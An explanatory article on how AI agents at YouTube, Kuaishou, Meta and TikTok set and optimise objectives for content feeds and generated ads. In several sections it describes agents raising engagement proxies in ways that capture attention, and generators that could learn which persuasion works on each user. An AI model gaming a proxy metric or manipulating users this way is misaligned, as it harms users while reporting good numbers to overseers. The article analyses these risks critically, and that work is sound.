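# Setting objectives for AI agents that run content feeds without rewarding the capture of attention

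## How feeds are ranked and what an objective is

A content feed is the stream of posts or videos that an app such as YouTube, Instagram or X shows a user who has not searched for anything. Software called a recommender system picks and orders the items. Until recently, engineers made most improvements to these systems themselves. They thought of a change, coded it, tested it on some users and kept it if the results looked good. Since 2025, AI agents have begun to take over parts of that job. An agent is an AI system that uses tools to pursue a goal over many steps, in this case by changing a feed and reading the results.

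An agent needs an objective, which is the quantity it is told to raise, together with any limits attached to it. The quantity is usually some form of engagement, meaning recorded behaviour such as clicks, watch time, comments, shares and return visits. Engagement is a proxy, or measurable substitute, for user welfare, which nobody can measure directly. User welfare is how well off the content leaves the user, by the user's own considered judgement. Engagement and welfare often rise together, but when they don't, an agent that works only for engagement can do harm while the metrics it reports all look good.

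In an invented example, a company runs a free video app funded by advertising. The company has given an agent control of the feed with a single instruction: "raise watch time".

### One request to the app

A feed's content pipeline is the chain of steps that makes or collects items, picks candidates for a user, ranks them and shows them. *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) divides the usual pipeline into four stages. Moderation removes items that break the platform's rules. Candidate generation cuts the remaining pool, which can run to billions of items, down to a shortlist. Ranking scores each item on the shortlist, and re-ranking then adjusts the order for other reasons, such as keeping one creator from filling the screen.

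Candidate generation has to be fast, but it can be crude. It only needs to narrow the pool to a few hundred items worth a closer look, according to *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, a Knight First Amendment Institute essay for non-specialists.

The closer look consists of predictions. Machine-learning models estimate how probable it is that this user will like this video, share it or tap "not interested", and how many minutes the user will watch. The value formula turns the estimates into one number:

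score = (weight 1 × prediction 1) + (weight 2 × prediction 2) + …

The models learn the predictions from data. The weights are a choice. Suppose the app's formula has four terms, and two videos have reached the ranking stage:

| Prediction | Weight | Bicycle repair lesson | Strangers arguing in car parks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes watched | 1 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Probability of a like | 2 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
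| Probability of a share | 5 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Probability of "not interested" | −20 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| **Score** | | **3.20** | **3.59** |

The arguments rank first because of an extra minute and a half of viewing. If someone doubles the penalty on "not interested" to −40, the order flips, with the repair lesson scoring 3.00 and the arguments 2.59, even though the user and the predictions haven't changed.

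Real formulas are longer but have the same structure. X, formerly Twitter, says that a model predicts engagement probabilities and that a weighted combination of them gives a post's final score. Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* reported that the company published the weights too in August 2026, but withheld the systems that predict whether a post breaks its rules. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* traces a single request through the published code. The system gathers a few thousand candidate posts, makes about sixty predictions for each, multiplies the predictions by their weights and adds the results. It selects 50 posts and shows 35, keeping the other 15 to replace any that fail a later visibility check. The system also re-ranks posts after the sum. For example, a second post by the same author keeps only 62.5% of its score.

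In that release, a predicted like had a weight of 0.5, a repost 1, a follow 4, a reply 5 and a copied link 20, according to The Space Lab's *X Phoenix Algorithm 2026 Just Revealed What Gets Reach* (2026). A predicted report to the moderators had a weight of −234. Each weight multiplies the probability that a particular viewer will take that action, not a count of what other people have done, so the claim that soon spread, that one report cancels 468 likes, is false. Reports are so rare that their probability needs a large multiplier to affect the score at all. By early December, the weight for a like had risen to 0.708, and the weight for "not interested" had gone from −43.2 in August to −55.72, according to Mick in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*.

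The system logs whatever the user on the bus does next, and the models train on that log. The ranking therefore determines what users can react to, and their reactions shape the next ranking. The Knight First Amendment Institute estimates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years leaves a record of reactions to more than half a million videos, assuming that the videos average 20 seconds and the user skips half of them.

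### Three levels of objective

An engineer who describes a feed as "maximising watch time" could mean one of three quite different things.

The lowest-level objective is the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. For a model that predicts minutes watched, the loss is the gap between predicted and actual minutes. A low loss shows that the model's forecasts are accurate, but not whether the behaviour it forecasts is worth having.

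The value formula is a level above the loss, and whoever writes it decides what the forecasts are for. Some feeds use reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to maximize its total score over time. That score, called the reward, serves the same purpose as the value formula.

The north-star metric is the slow, high-level measure a company ultimately uses to judge a change. A typical example is the number of people who still use the app months later.

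*Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the levels fit together at YouTube, where agents already work on the ranking model. It treats the task as one optimisation inside another. The inner one trains a model to the lowest loss under a fixed configuration, which consists of the model's design and the definition of its reward. The outer one searches for the configuration whose trained model does best on the north-star metrics with live users, within constraints such as the cost of training. A low loss does not guarantee good results on those metrics, because a model can become very good at predicting a badly chosen reward. Losses also can't be compared between rewards. A model that learns a reward made only of clicks will show a lower loss than one that learns clicks plus satisfaction, because the combined reward is harder to learn.

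Companies also have several measures near the top, which differ mainly in how long they take to give a result. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) drew on a workshop with people from seven large platforms for *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*. In their scheme, tests of one or two weeks help teams decide whether to launch a feature, and comparisons over six to twelve months serve as team goals. Company-wide totals, such as revenue or daily active users, rank above both.

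"Raise watch time" could belong at almost any of these levels, so a company that gives this instruction leaves the agent to choose among three objectives. If the agent takes it to mean predicted minutes per video, it has a reason to fill the feed with long videos. If it means minutes per user per day over a two-week test, shorter videos that follow one another without a pause might do better. If it means minutes over a year, it matters whether people get sick of the app and delete it.

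### How a change earns its place

Platforms usually measure the effect of a change with an A/B test, an experiment that shows the change to a random group of users and compares them with the rest. Because the groups are random, the change is the likely cause of any difference larger than ordinary noise. Effects on a platform as large as YouTube are tiny. One new reward definition written by Wang and colleagues' agent raised a YouTube-wide metric by 0.05%, with an interval from 0.02% to 0.08%, and a small app running the same test could fail to detect an effect of that size.

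Few companies want to raise one metric regardless of the effect on others, so they add guardrail metrics, which a change must not worsen beyond a set limit. The YouTube agent's instructions include such a limit, under which one unnamed metric must not rise by more than 1%. For the video app, a guardrail might rule out any change that raises "not interested" taps by more than 1%, however many minutes of viewing it adds.

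Short tests miss slow effects, so platforms use a holdout, a random group of users whom they keep off a set of changes for months to measure the combined long-run effect. Longer measurement can reverse the result of a short test. Cunningham and colleagues cite a case in which YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and had risen relative to the holdout group. An agent told to raise watch time would have dropped the change if it had only the first three weeks of data.

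### Why engagement became the usual proxy

Early recommender systems asked users for ratings. GroupLens, which filtered posts on the Usenet discussion boards in the 1990s, let users rate a post with a single keystroke, and Netflix began with star ratings. But most people would not rate everything they read or watched, as the Partnership on AI's *Beyond Engagement* recounts, so designers turned to things users already did, such as clicking. By the mid-2000s, Google News was using click histories to personalise its stories.

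Data on users' behaviour arrives immediately and for every item, which no survey can match. A company may care about keeping users happy for years, but that goal is of little help to a program that has to pick the next video now, because there is no good method for tracing a user's long-term happiness back to a single recommendation. A click or a minute of viewing can be tied directly to the recommendation and costs nothing to collect.

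Ranking by engagement also seems to keep people coming back. When researchers moved some users to roughly chronological feeds in 2020, time spent over the next three months fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues collected. The chronological feeds replaced the platforms' full ranking systems, which contain much besides engagement predictions, so the drop can't be attributed to removing those predictions alone.

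Advertising businesses also have a financial reason to increase usage, because they sell attention. Moehring and colleagues point out that companies reward product teams for short-term gains in usage. Meta (2025) told investors that better recommendations had increased time spent on Facebook by 5% in a single quarter, and on Threads by 10%. A year later, Meta (2026) reported quarterly revenue of $64.6 billion, up 26%. The company linked its AI spending to "substantial incremental advertising revenue" through stronger engagement and better-targeted recommendations, as quoted in TheWrap's *For Meta, $10 Billion in Social Media-Related Legal Fees Is a Blip*.

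Welfare has none of these advantages. Wang and colleagues call user satisfaction delayed, sparse and non-differentiable. Non-differentiable means that no smooth formula connects satisfaction to the model's settings, so training can't calculate which way to adjust them. Surveys help, but users stop answering when asked too many questions, and those who answer differ from those who don't. Few users provide this information through an app's controls either. Platform staff at a Partnership on AI workshop estimated that one or two percent of users ever adjust one.

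A proxy tends to stop tracking its target once someone optimises it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. Minutes watched may be a fair sign of what users value when nobody is trying to increase it, but a much poorer one after an agent has spent months looking for ways to do so. News sites ran into this problem early, when their systems treated a click on a headline as evidence that the story was worth reading. Publishers learned to write clickbait, headlines that attracted clicks even when the stories weren't worth reading.

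### Attention capture and time gladly spent

Watch time can be a sign that users value what they see. Jonathan Stray, one of the organisers of this line of research, argues in *Ranking Content on Signals Other Than User Engagement* (Tech Policy Press) that people spend more time on things that matter to them, and that someone who returns to a product for months or years is probably getting something out of it. For example, a user who watches forty minutes of bicycle repair and then fixes their bicycle is glad to have spent the time.

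Attention capture means getting users to give time or clicks that, on reflection, they would not want to give. Two users of an app might each watch forty minutes of car-park arguments, and only one of them might wish the time back. Both add the same forty minutes to the agent's score, and neither has recorded whether they regret watching.

Some signals reflect captured attention more than others. Moehring and colleagues place them on a scale from impulsive, such as scrolling for a long time, to deliberative, such as choosing among several videos, though they concede that people also write long comments in a rage. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* approved of the formula Twitter published in 2023 because it appeared to leave out dwell time, the seconds a user pauses over a post. It warned that ranking by pauses amplifies whatever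 people "can't help rubbernecking". The August 2026 formula does count dwell time, at 0.004 per predicted second, so 125 predicted seconds carry the same weight as a like predicted with certainty. That same month, Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) described a study which found that X's feed treats outrage as interest.

Capture need not involve outrage, though. According to Edelson (2025), in *A New Framework for Understanding Algorithmic Feeds and How to Fix Them*, platforms that maximise watch time also tend to recommend low-intensity material because people tend to end intense experiences sooner, pleasant or not. The app's agent may do better with mildly absorbing material that gives people little reason to stop.

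Someone has to turn "raise watch time" into an objective that credits the agent for the first user's forty minutes but not for the second's. They start by listing what the agent can change, since an objective that is safe for an agent that can adjust only four weights may not be safe for one that can rewrite the reward or make the videos. Next they review past objectives, because platforms have already tried several on very large numbers of people. They then define welfare for this app's users and choose the signals that will represent it. Once they have a draft objective, they look for ways to raise the score that help nobody, and then limit what the agent may do. They test on live users after those limits are in place. The company also has to decide who approves the objective and who may change it later.

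## What an agent running a feed can change

How far an agent can go in following an instruction such as "raise watch time" depends on which parts of the feed it can change, who must approve each change, and which measurements it receives.

In 2026, teams at Meta, Kuaishou and YouTube each published an account of an agent that works on live recommendations. Meta's agent shifts resources between parts of a recommender, Kuaishou's writes new ranking formulas, and YouTube's can rewrite the reward that the ranking model learns from.

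### Choosing where candidates come from

The Meta agent has the narrowest powers of the three. *CORAL* (Azhar, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes its work on a video service that draws its candidates from several separate sources. Each source's share of a fixed budget limits how many videos it can put forward. Engineers usually set such shares by hand and seldom revisit them, but the agent resets them every three days.

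At the start of each cycle, software collects statistics on each source, such as how many videos it supplies, how many pass the later stages and how often users watch them. A large language model reads these statistics and a record of the last three cycles. It estimates the effect of its previous change, then proposes a larger or smaller share for each source. A conventional optimiser checks the total and, if it exceeds the budget, substitutes the closest proposal that fits. The new shares go straight to the live recommender, and their measured effect goes into the record for the next cycle.

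Azhar and colleagues write the task as a constrained maximisation:

choose s to maximise Jₜ(s), subject to cₜ(s) ≤ B

Here s is the set of shares, J the business objective, c the cost of serving users and B the budget. The subscript t marks the cycle, because the best shares change as videos and users do. The company operating the system chooses J. Azhar and colleagues take it to be engagement, which on this service means viewing sessions and watch time, and they prompt the model to reallocate the budget "to improve engagement".

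A company could replace J with a survey score without changing the mathematics, but every three days it would need enough survey answers about each source's videos to tell which sources should get more room in the feed.

The agent's first proposal produced a small gain in watch time and no detectable change in sessions. Its second proposal moved budget more aggressively but overcorrected and had no measurable effect. After several more cycles, the agent reached an allocation that raised sessions by 0.16% and watch time by 0.15% in an experiment on millions of users, at no extra serving cost. It then made separate allocations for different groups of users. For new users with little history, it favoured sources that rely on a video's content and the current context, and these users' sessions rose by 0.23%.

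On a second platform, Azhar and colleagues instead had the agent cut computing costs while keeping engagement steady. The first round saved millions of dollars a year. The second increased those savings by 44%, with no statistically detectable change in engagement.

An agent that controls candidate sources can affect what people see without changing any ranking weights. If the video app has one source for channels a user follows and another for whatever is spreading fastest, the agent can bring in more car-park arguments by enlarging the second source's share.

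The agent's memory covers nine days. YouTube's test of ranking tabloid-style videos lower took months to show a gain, so an agent with this memory would have recorded a loss and then forgotten the change before the gain appeared. Azhar and colleagues kept the memory short because old results can mislead when conditions shift. They describe the cycle and the memory length as sensible defaults that they did not tune.

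A person supervises the loop but doesn't approve each new allocation before it goes live. Azhar and colleagues expect automated guardrails to gradually take over this supervision as confidence in the agent grows.

### Writing the ranking formula

Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, gives its agents access to production code. *AgentX* (Lao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) divides their work into four stages. A brainstorming agent turns a request to improve some metric into a short list of proposals, using past experiments, documentation, queries on user data and published research. A developing agent writes and checks the code. An evaluation agent manages the A/B test and marks the change as one to keep, extend or discard. The fourth stage looks for recurring mistakes in the agents' records and rewrites one agent's instructions at a time, keeping the rewrite if it scores better on replayed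 tasks.

Engineers approve, revise, defer or reject the shortlisted ideas. They also create the A/B experiment on the company's testing platform, which the agent is not allowed to do. The agent needs their explicit permission before it starts a gradual rollout.

Lao and colleagues ran three copies of the system for three weeks on the main feed and on a local-services business. The copies produced 374 ideas, of which 106 passed review, 100 reached live users and 10 did well enough to launch. Eight of the ten were for the main feed, where they raised time spent on the app by a combined 0.561%. The other two brought in more than 100 million yuan in annualised revenue.

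The other 268 ideas were rejected mostly for practical reasons. In 64.7% of cases, the parameter that the agent wanted to change was unavailable, usually because another experiment was using it. Another 14.5% needed data about users or videos that the production system didn't have. Only 1.2% were rejected because of a weak hypothesis, a risk to a guardrail metric or a likely null result. The review kept experiments from conflicting, but these figures give little evidence that it often stopped ideas because of their possible effects on users.

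In one of the launched changes, an agent recognised a problem with its proxy and then fixed something else. The goal was to increase watch time in the main feed while holding steady "real-show", a metric that appears to count videos actually displayed. The brainstorming agent produced five ideas and chose to reward post-consumption value, a score built from what people do after watching a video, such as sharing, saving or replaying it. It reasoned that these actions can reveal lasting value that clicks and minutes watched miss.

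The developing agent wrote this formula:

S₁ = B_r × (1 + βP)

B_r is a base score for relevance, P is the post-consumption score and β is a fixed weight. A video with a higher P gets a larger bonus. In the A/B test, watch time rose by 0.021% on one measure and 0.034% per person, gains too small to be statistically reliable. Active devices fell by 0.023%, and average use per device among 18- to 30-year-olds fell by 0.032%. Measures of the videos' variety and novelty also fell slightly.

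The evaluation agent judged the boost too noisy. The likely reason, it concluded, was that the formula rewarded every video with a high P, including bait that gets people to share or replay it without being any good. It also noted that the formula did nothing to protect watch time and gave the same weight to heavy and light users. The second version was:

S₂ = B_d × (1 + β(u) × G(P)), where G(P) = max(P − τ, 0)

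The base score B_d now favours viewing duration, and the weight β(u) depends on how active the user is. G, which Lao and colleagues call a quality gate, gives no bonus to a video whose P is below the threshold τ. Above τ, the bonus grows with P. This version raised watch time by 0.071% and real-show by 0.118%. Lao and colleagues report that the user-experience guardrails stayed stable, but they give no second-round figures for active devices, younger users or variety.

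The gate adds no information about quality beyond P. Suppose the video app tries both formulas with β at 0.5 and τ at 0.4. The bicycle repair lesson has a P of 0.3, because some viewers save it for later. The car-park arguments have a P of 0.8, because people replay the shouting and send it to friends. The first formula gives the lesson a 15% bonus and the arguments a 40% bonus. The second gives the lesson no bonus and the arguments 20%, and its new base score also favours the arguments because they hold people longer.

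A threshold can still help if bait tends to get middling scores, or if most of the noise comes from small values of P. Lao and colleagues don't report whether the amount of bait in the feed fell. To separate bait from value more directly, the formula would need evidence from another source, such as "not interested" taps or a survey the next day. One of the five original ideas, "negative-feedback-sensitive user protection", suggested a similar approach, but the brainstorming agent didn't choose it.

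The system then stored the lesson that post-consumption value works better with a gate, a weight adjusted for activity and a base score tied to duration. A later agent that reads this record will find a recommendation supported mainly by an increase in watch time.

AgentX can also act on inferences about individual users. In the local-services business, it used a second model that analyzed people's histories and profiles. In one example, the model inferred that a user who worked as a driver and had searched for vehicle prices had an unmet interest in car advertisements. AgentX used such findings to give the relevant advertisements stronger placement, and revenue from a large group of users rose by 4.7%.

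### Rewriting the reward

YouTube's agents can change what counts as success for the ranking model. Wang and colleagues write their two-level problem as follows:

θ*(Φ) = the θ that minimises L(D; θ, Φ)

Φ* = the Φ that maximises M(θ*(Φ)), subject to G(Φ) ≤ C

The first line describes ordinary training, where θ is the model's settings, L is the loss and D is the user logs. The second describes the agents' search for the best configuration Φ, where M is the north-star metrics and C is the limit on some cost G, such as the cost of training. This G is not Kuaishou's quality gate. Because Φ includes the definition of the reward, an agent searching for the best Φ can change what the model is trained to optimize.

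Two agents share the search. The offline agent wakes every five minutes to propose configurations, start training jobs and score the results on recorded data. The online agent runs once a day to rank the candidates, give the best ones some live traffic and end experiments on those that have dropped in the ranking. Both read an experiment journal, which holds every configuration tried, its offline score and any results from live users. Engineers supply the initial research idea and review the final metrics.

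For each part of the model, the offline agent prompts a language model to act as a different specialist, called a persona. One persona changes the training algorithm and another changes the neural network's structure. Neither changes the reward, so a lower loss means a better forecast of the same thing, and the agent can rank its attempts by loss.

The reward persona first queries the user logs for patterns. Wang and colleagues give the example of checking whether videos that people share also have higher watch times. The persona then writes a new reward based on what it found and trains a model on that reward. Because losses under different rewards aren't comparable, it scores the model with a separate measure. One is long-watch correlation, which is how closely the model's predictions match the occasions when people watched for longer than a set duration. Others include correlation with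 retention and with repeat viewing.

All of these measures track behaviour on the platform. Wang and colleagues say the persona's objective is to find signals that are "highly predictive of user engagement". A reward that promotes videos people watch for a long time and later regret will do well on long-watch correlation. Only the north-star metrics could then reveal the mistake, and Wang and colleagues don't name them, listing them in the published prompts only as "Metric#1" and "Metric#2".

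The reward that YouTube launched came from roughly a hundred possible signals and combinations, including watch time, survey answers and retention. The old reward had the form (A + B) × C, and the agent multiplied all of it by a new factor, based on a signal of whether the user is actively engaging with content on the site. In the published code fragment, the factor starts at 1 and falls as an unnamed quantity rises, apparently down to a floor.

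Because the factor multiplies everything else, it can reduce the credit for any kind of viewing. That might help users, for instance by discounting videos that play to someone who has fallen asleep, but it might also favour videos that keep people tapping and arguing. Without the name of the signal, an outsider can't tell which effect is more likely.

Wang and colleagues report the effects of the main launches on the page where people watch videos, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

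| Change | YouTube-wide metric | Metric for the watch page |
|---|---|---|
| New training algorithm | +0.06% (0.03 to 0.09) | +0.12% (0.05 to 0.19) |
| New network structure | +0.06% (0.02 to 0.11) | +0.14% (0.08 to 0.21) |
| New reward definition | +0.05% (0.02 to 0.08) | +0.17% (0.13 to 0.22) |
| Retuned reward settings | +0.05% (0.01 to 0.08) | +0.21% (0.13 to 0.29) |

The two reward changes had the largest estimated effects on the watch page, although the intervals overlap. The agent had no offline score for the retuned settings and learned only from experiments on live users. Engineers had spent several months looking for settings that improved both metrics, and in two weeks the agent found a combination of four that did. On average, the agents' improvements beat 64% of the previous six months' manual launches on the YouTube-wide metric and 73% on the watch-page metric.

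### Agents that work to a fixed objective

Other companies have not let the agent change the objective. *AutoLR* (Zhang, Chen and Xiao, 2026) describes an agent at NetEase that improves the feeds of a gaming-community app. Before each training run, a check sends back any proposal that would alter the objective or the code that evaluates it. Engineers decide which candidates to test live and which to launch. The agent completed 1,586 offline evaluations, and nine changes have launch reviews with positive results. Eight of the nine increased total viewing time, by 1.0% to 1.7% each. The engineers had asked for this result, since the fixed offline score combines clicks and watch time.

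A fixed objective can still be a bad one, as a second Meta team found with an agent that improves search suggestions. Li, Liang and Raj (2026), in *MLE Agents*, first scored the agent on how well its models predicted clicks. That score gave too much credit for easy cases, in which people were plainly heading for a particular result, and offline improvements often failed to carry over to live users. The engineers diagnosed the fault and wrote a new objective:

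loss = 0.3 × error in predicting clicks + 0.7 × error in predicting later actions

The engineers chose the weights because, in earlier experiments, better predictions of later actions had accompanied better live results. Under the new objective, the agent completed 1,097 trials in 31 days and kept 325 changes. The final model increased the number of searches by 0.23%, give or take 0.15 percentage points. It also made suggestions appear more slowly, a delay that the agent's objective did not take into account. The engineers had corrected the objective to match engagement more closely, and a rise in searches doesn't show whether people found what they wanted any faster.

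*A/B Agent* (Jiang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a Kuaishou system for shopping videos that uses the results of each live test to choose the next strategy and its settings. The system raised a measure of sales value by 4.829%. The agents in *DualEvolve* (2026) revise both the recommender's code and the workflow they use to plan and judge their own experiments.

### What changes when trials are cheap

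YouTube's agents run on the order of 100 experiments a week, compared with 1 to 10 for engineers using the older workflow. Wang and colleagues put the cost of the language models at about $20,000 over six months. Azhar and colleagues estimate tens of dollars for each of Meta's two deployments. Training the candidate models costs much more. Li and colleagues report that the 31-day search campaign at Meta used about 360,000 hours of graphics-processor time. Even so, the supply of ideas and of people to code them no longer limits how fast experiments can run.

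The more trials an agent runs, the more likely it is to find a change that raises the metric for a bad reason. Suppose one idea in 500 raises the video app's watch time only by capturing attention and passes every check. A team that tests five ideas a week will find one about every two years. An agent that tests 100 a week will find one about every five weeks, even if its ideas are no worse than the team's. Running many tests also produces more false winners, and the company needs separate statistical precautions to catch those.

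Cheap trials also make small gains worth keeping. Lao and colleagues compare one AgentX worker with one engineer:

| Per worker, per week | AgentX | Engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments running at once | 12 | 1.5 |
| Launchable changes | 1.1 | 0.08 |
| Added time on the app | 0.0623% | 0.0167% |
| Share of all ideas that become launchable | 2.7% | 5.1% |

The engineer's ideas succeeded almost twice as often, and each success was probably worth more. Dividing the gains by the launches gives about 0.2% of added app time per change for the engineer, and about 0.07% for each of AgentX's main-feed changes. The agent achieved a larger total gain by making many more attempts. Small harms can also add up across launches. If fifty launches each reduce something by 0.02%, the total loss is about 1%, though every test may have been too small to detect its share.

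Remembering failed experiments helps make an agent effective. When Wang and colleagues removed the experiment journal from their agent's prompt, its standardised loss worsened from −0.84 to 1.05. AgentX stores the cause of each failure for later agents to use, and Li and colleagues keep a list headed "What Didn't Work".

But an experiment counts as a failure only by the metrics the company gave the agent. If the video app's agent shows fewer car-park arguments and watch time drops, the change goes on the list of failures, even if users were glad of it, and later agents will avoid similar ideas. A company that changes its objective should also review the agent's memory, since many of the old verdicts may no longer hold.

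Meanwhile, people look at each change less closely. Wang and colleagues put the engineering time per experiment at zero hours under the agent workflow, compared with one to ten hours a week previously. An engineer who builds a ranking change by hand has a chance to consider which videos it will promote, but someone reviewing the results of a hundred experiments will mostly see numbers and can more easily miss a harm that no metric covers.

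None of the published accounts of the YouTube, Kuaishou and Meta feed agents includes a survey result, a measure of regret or any other direct evidence of how users felt about the changed feed, though the companies may collect such evidence privately. Lao and colleagues say that user-experience guardrails held in the post-consumption case but do not list them. Azhar and colleagues report sessions, watch time and cost.

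*AURA* (2026) describes a system, already in use on two unnamed platforms, whose agents start instead from records of individual sessions. They diagnose how the recommender "benefits and fails users", trace each failure to a likely cause in the code and propose a repair. They have read-only access to the data, and a named engineer must approve a finding before anyone acts on it. However, the system uses engagement data to pick the sessions, so an hour of watching that a user enjoyed but regretted the next morning may look like a success.

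## When the agent also makes the content

The feed agents at YouTube, Kuaishou and Meta choose among videos that people have already made. If users of the video app respond strongly to car-park arguments, such an agent can promote the most gripping ones. An agent that generates videos can also show arguments that nobody filmed.

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *NextAds*, propose a system that would make video ads to suit each user. They express the change as two maximisations:

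choosing: v = the video in P that maximises U(v | u, p, c)

generating: v = the video in V that maximises U(v | u, p, c)

P is a finite pool of finished videos, and V is the space of all videos the system could make. U is the value of showing video v to user u, given product p and context c. Since V includes everything in P, the highest U in V is at least as high as the highest U in P. The larger space is useful if U measures something worth having. If U is watch time, the agent can look for videos that hold people longer than anything in the pool, including videos that people would regret watching.

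In an ordinary feed, a skip affects which video comes next, but in Xu and colleagues' design it affects how the system makes the next video, so an early swipe leads to a faster opening. The ads can also build on one another. Someone who might buy an espresso machine first sees a story about rushing out in the morning and waiting for coffee. Later ads show a cosy routine at home and a weekend brunch, and the last one presents the machine and urges the user to buy it. Xu and colleagues warn that a system like this could learn which forms of persuasion work on each person.

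In their exploratory tests, generating ads to fit a user's tastes and the surrounding video also lowered the ads' diversity, as scored by an AI judge, from 9.64 to 2.80 out of 10.

### From predicted interests to finished videos

*NextAds* is a proposal, but Kuaishou has deployed a generative system in its advertising business. *Recommendation as Generation* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works.

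The system represents each video by two sets of codes, one for content, such as objects and topics, and one for style, including rhythm and atmosphere. In Cheng and colleagues' tests, each set had four codes with 8,192 possible values apiece, which allows about 2 × 10³¹ combinations. That is far more than the number of videos any library could hold, though many of the combinations may not correspond to a sensible video.

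A recommendation model takes a user's profile and history and predicts the codes of a video that the user would respond to. Earlier systems of this type then retrieve an existing video with similar codes. Kuaishou's system instead passes the codes to an instruction model, which writes a shot-by-shot script that includes product details. Three agents carry out the script. One plans the scenes, another handles speech and music, and a third adds subtitles, effects and prompts to buy. They use video-generation tools to make the footage and are limited to two rounds of revision.

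Making a video takes about three minutes, while predicting a user's interests takes about a tenth of a second, so the system makes videos in advance and stores them by code. If it has no video for a user's predicted codes, it shows the nearest match and queues the missing video to be made. The system therefore makes each video for a predicted taste, which many users may share, rather than for one person.

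The reward that trains the system has this form:

R = F − λₐ × max(τₐ − A, 0) − λ_q × max(τ_q − Q, 0)

F is user feedback, A is how well the video matches the predicted interests, and Q is its quality. Each τ is a minimum level, and each λ sets the penalty for falling below it. Training adjusts the penalties according to how far the videos fall short of the minimums. For the video agents, each minimum is 1.1 standard deviations above the average score before this stage of training. User feedback is the main objective, and interest match and quality are constraints. Engineers also use this arrangement well outside content feeds.

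Suppose the video app adopts this reward, with both minimums at 0.6 and both penalties at 2:

| Generated video | F | A | Q | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair lesson, beautifully made | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Argument, adequately made | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Argument, roughly made | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.35 |

The quality constraint gives the agent a good reason to tidy up the rough argument but no reason to prefer the lesson, because quality above the minimum doesn't increase the agent's reward.

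The three terms also measure less than their names suggest. Kuaishou's F adds up clicks, likes, saves and purchases, plus the engagement its ranking models predict. A compares the video with codes inferred from past behaviour. Q covers the look of the video, the match between sound and picture, and the effects. None of them measures whether the video is accurate or whether the user was glad to see it.

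In live tests, ad revenue rose by 1.87% compared with Kuaishou's existing generative recommender, which retrieves finished videos. Cheng and colleagues credit the gain to personalised generation, but they also report that the new codes raised revenue by 0.902% when the system still chose from the fixed pool. Generation and its associated training therefore added about one percentage point. In a separate comparison, 20 people preferred the agents' videos to those from a hand-built workflow 52.9% of the time and preferred the workflow's videos 34.4% of the time. These judges included engineers, product managers and advertising clients, whose idea of a good ad may differ from a viewer's.

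All these results come from advertising, where revenue is the natural measure of success. They don't show whether users would welcome generated videos in the rest of the feed. The design could easily extend there, though, because the instruction model can also write scripts without product details. Cheng and colleagues give non-advertising videos as an example of when it would.

### Training the maker on clicks

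TikTok's ad generator learns from clicks in a more controlled way, and a second reward model checks for some of the faults that clicks may not reveal. *AgenticGen* (Bu, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that first selects from more than a dozen strategies, such as changing the music, remixing clips or generating new footage. It then writes a detailed draft, which video models and editing software turn into an ad. It sometimes looks up top-performing ads and writes a storyboard that imitates their narrative patterns.

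TikTok sets aside some of its traffic to find out which ads work. The agent makes 12 videos for each product, and the platform shows them to users at random so that its usual ranking can't favour any of them. A video's result counts only after 1,000 showings. The videos with the highest and lowest click-through rates (the share of showings that lead to a click) then form a training pair. Bu and colleagues collected a million pairs in a month.

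A reward model learns to score videos from these pairs, and its scores then serve as the training signal for the agent. It minimises:

loss = −log σ(r(V⁺) − r(V⁻))

Here r is the score, V⁺ is the video with more clicks and V⁻ is the one with fewer. The function σ turns the difference between the scores into a probability. The loss shrinks as the model scores the more-clicked video further above the other. On new pairs, the model picked the more-clicked video 60.85% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

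Some of its errors are probably due to noise in the clicks. If all 12 videos had a true click-through rate of 3% and exactly 1,000 showings each, the best and worst would still differ by about 1.8 percentage points on average. The agent would learn nothing about what users prefer from a pair like that. Bu and colleagues also point out that the model lacks the information about individual users that TikTok's own click predictors have.

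Bu and colleagues added the second reward model because a video can do well online and still contain glitches or clickbait. TikTok's advertising experts wrote a rubric, and three annotators used it to compare each pair of videos. The researchers kept 10,000 pairs on which all three agreed. These pairs give the model clear examples but leave out the disputed cases, which may well include borderline clickbait. On new pairs, the trained model's choice matched the annotators' 69.5% of the time but matched the more-clicked video only 53.3% of the time.

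The agent's final reward gives the click-based score a weight of 0.6 and the rubric score 0.4. To see what each part contributed, Bu and colleagues trained versions of the agent on different rewards and compared their videos with those of the agent before this training:

| Reward used in training | Wins on predicted clicks | Wins on the rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Click-based score only | 61.04% | 51.74% |
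| Rubric only | 50.78% | 60.24% |
| Both | 60.52% | 55.86% |

Agents trained on only one measure, either clicks or the rubric, barely improved on the other. An agent trained on a mix of the two gave up only half a percentage point on clicks and gained about four points on the rubric. This is encouraging for a company worried about clickbait.

However, the same two reward models supplied the training signal and decided the wins, so the table doesn't show that people would have noticed an improvement. The rubric includes platform-native style and "attention grabbing strength" alongside coherence and consistency with the product. It doesn't measure user welfare, so an absorbing ad that a user later resented could score well.

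In a live test, the agent trained on the combined reward raised click-through by 2.72% over the earlier agent. The share of clicks that led to a purchase or other action the advertiser wanted rose by 2.63%. This is some evidence that clickbait didn't surge, since people who click on a misleading ad should be less likely to follow through. Bu and colleagues don't report a live comparison with an agent trained only on clicks, or any figures for complaints or regret.

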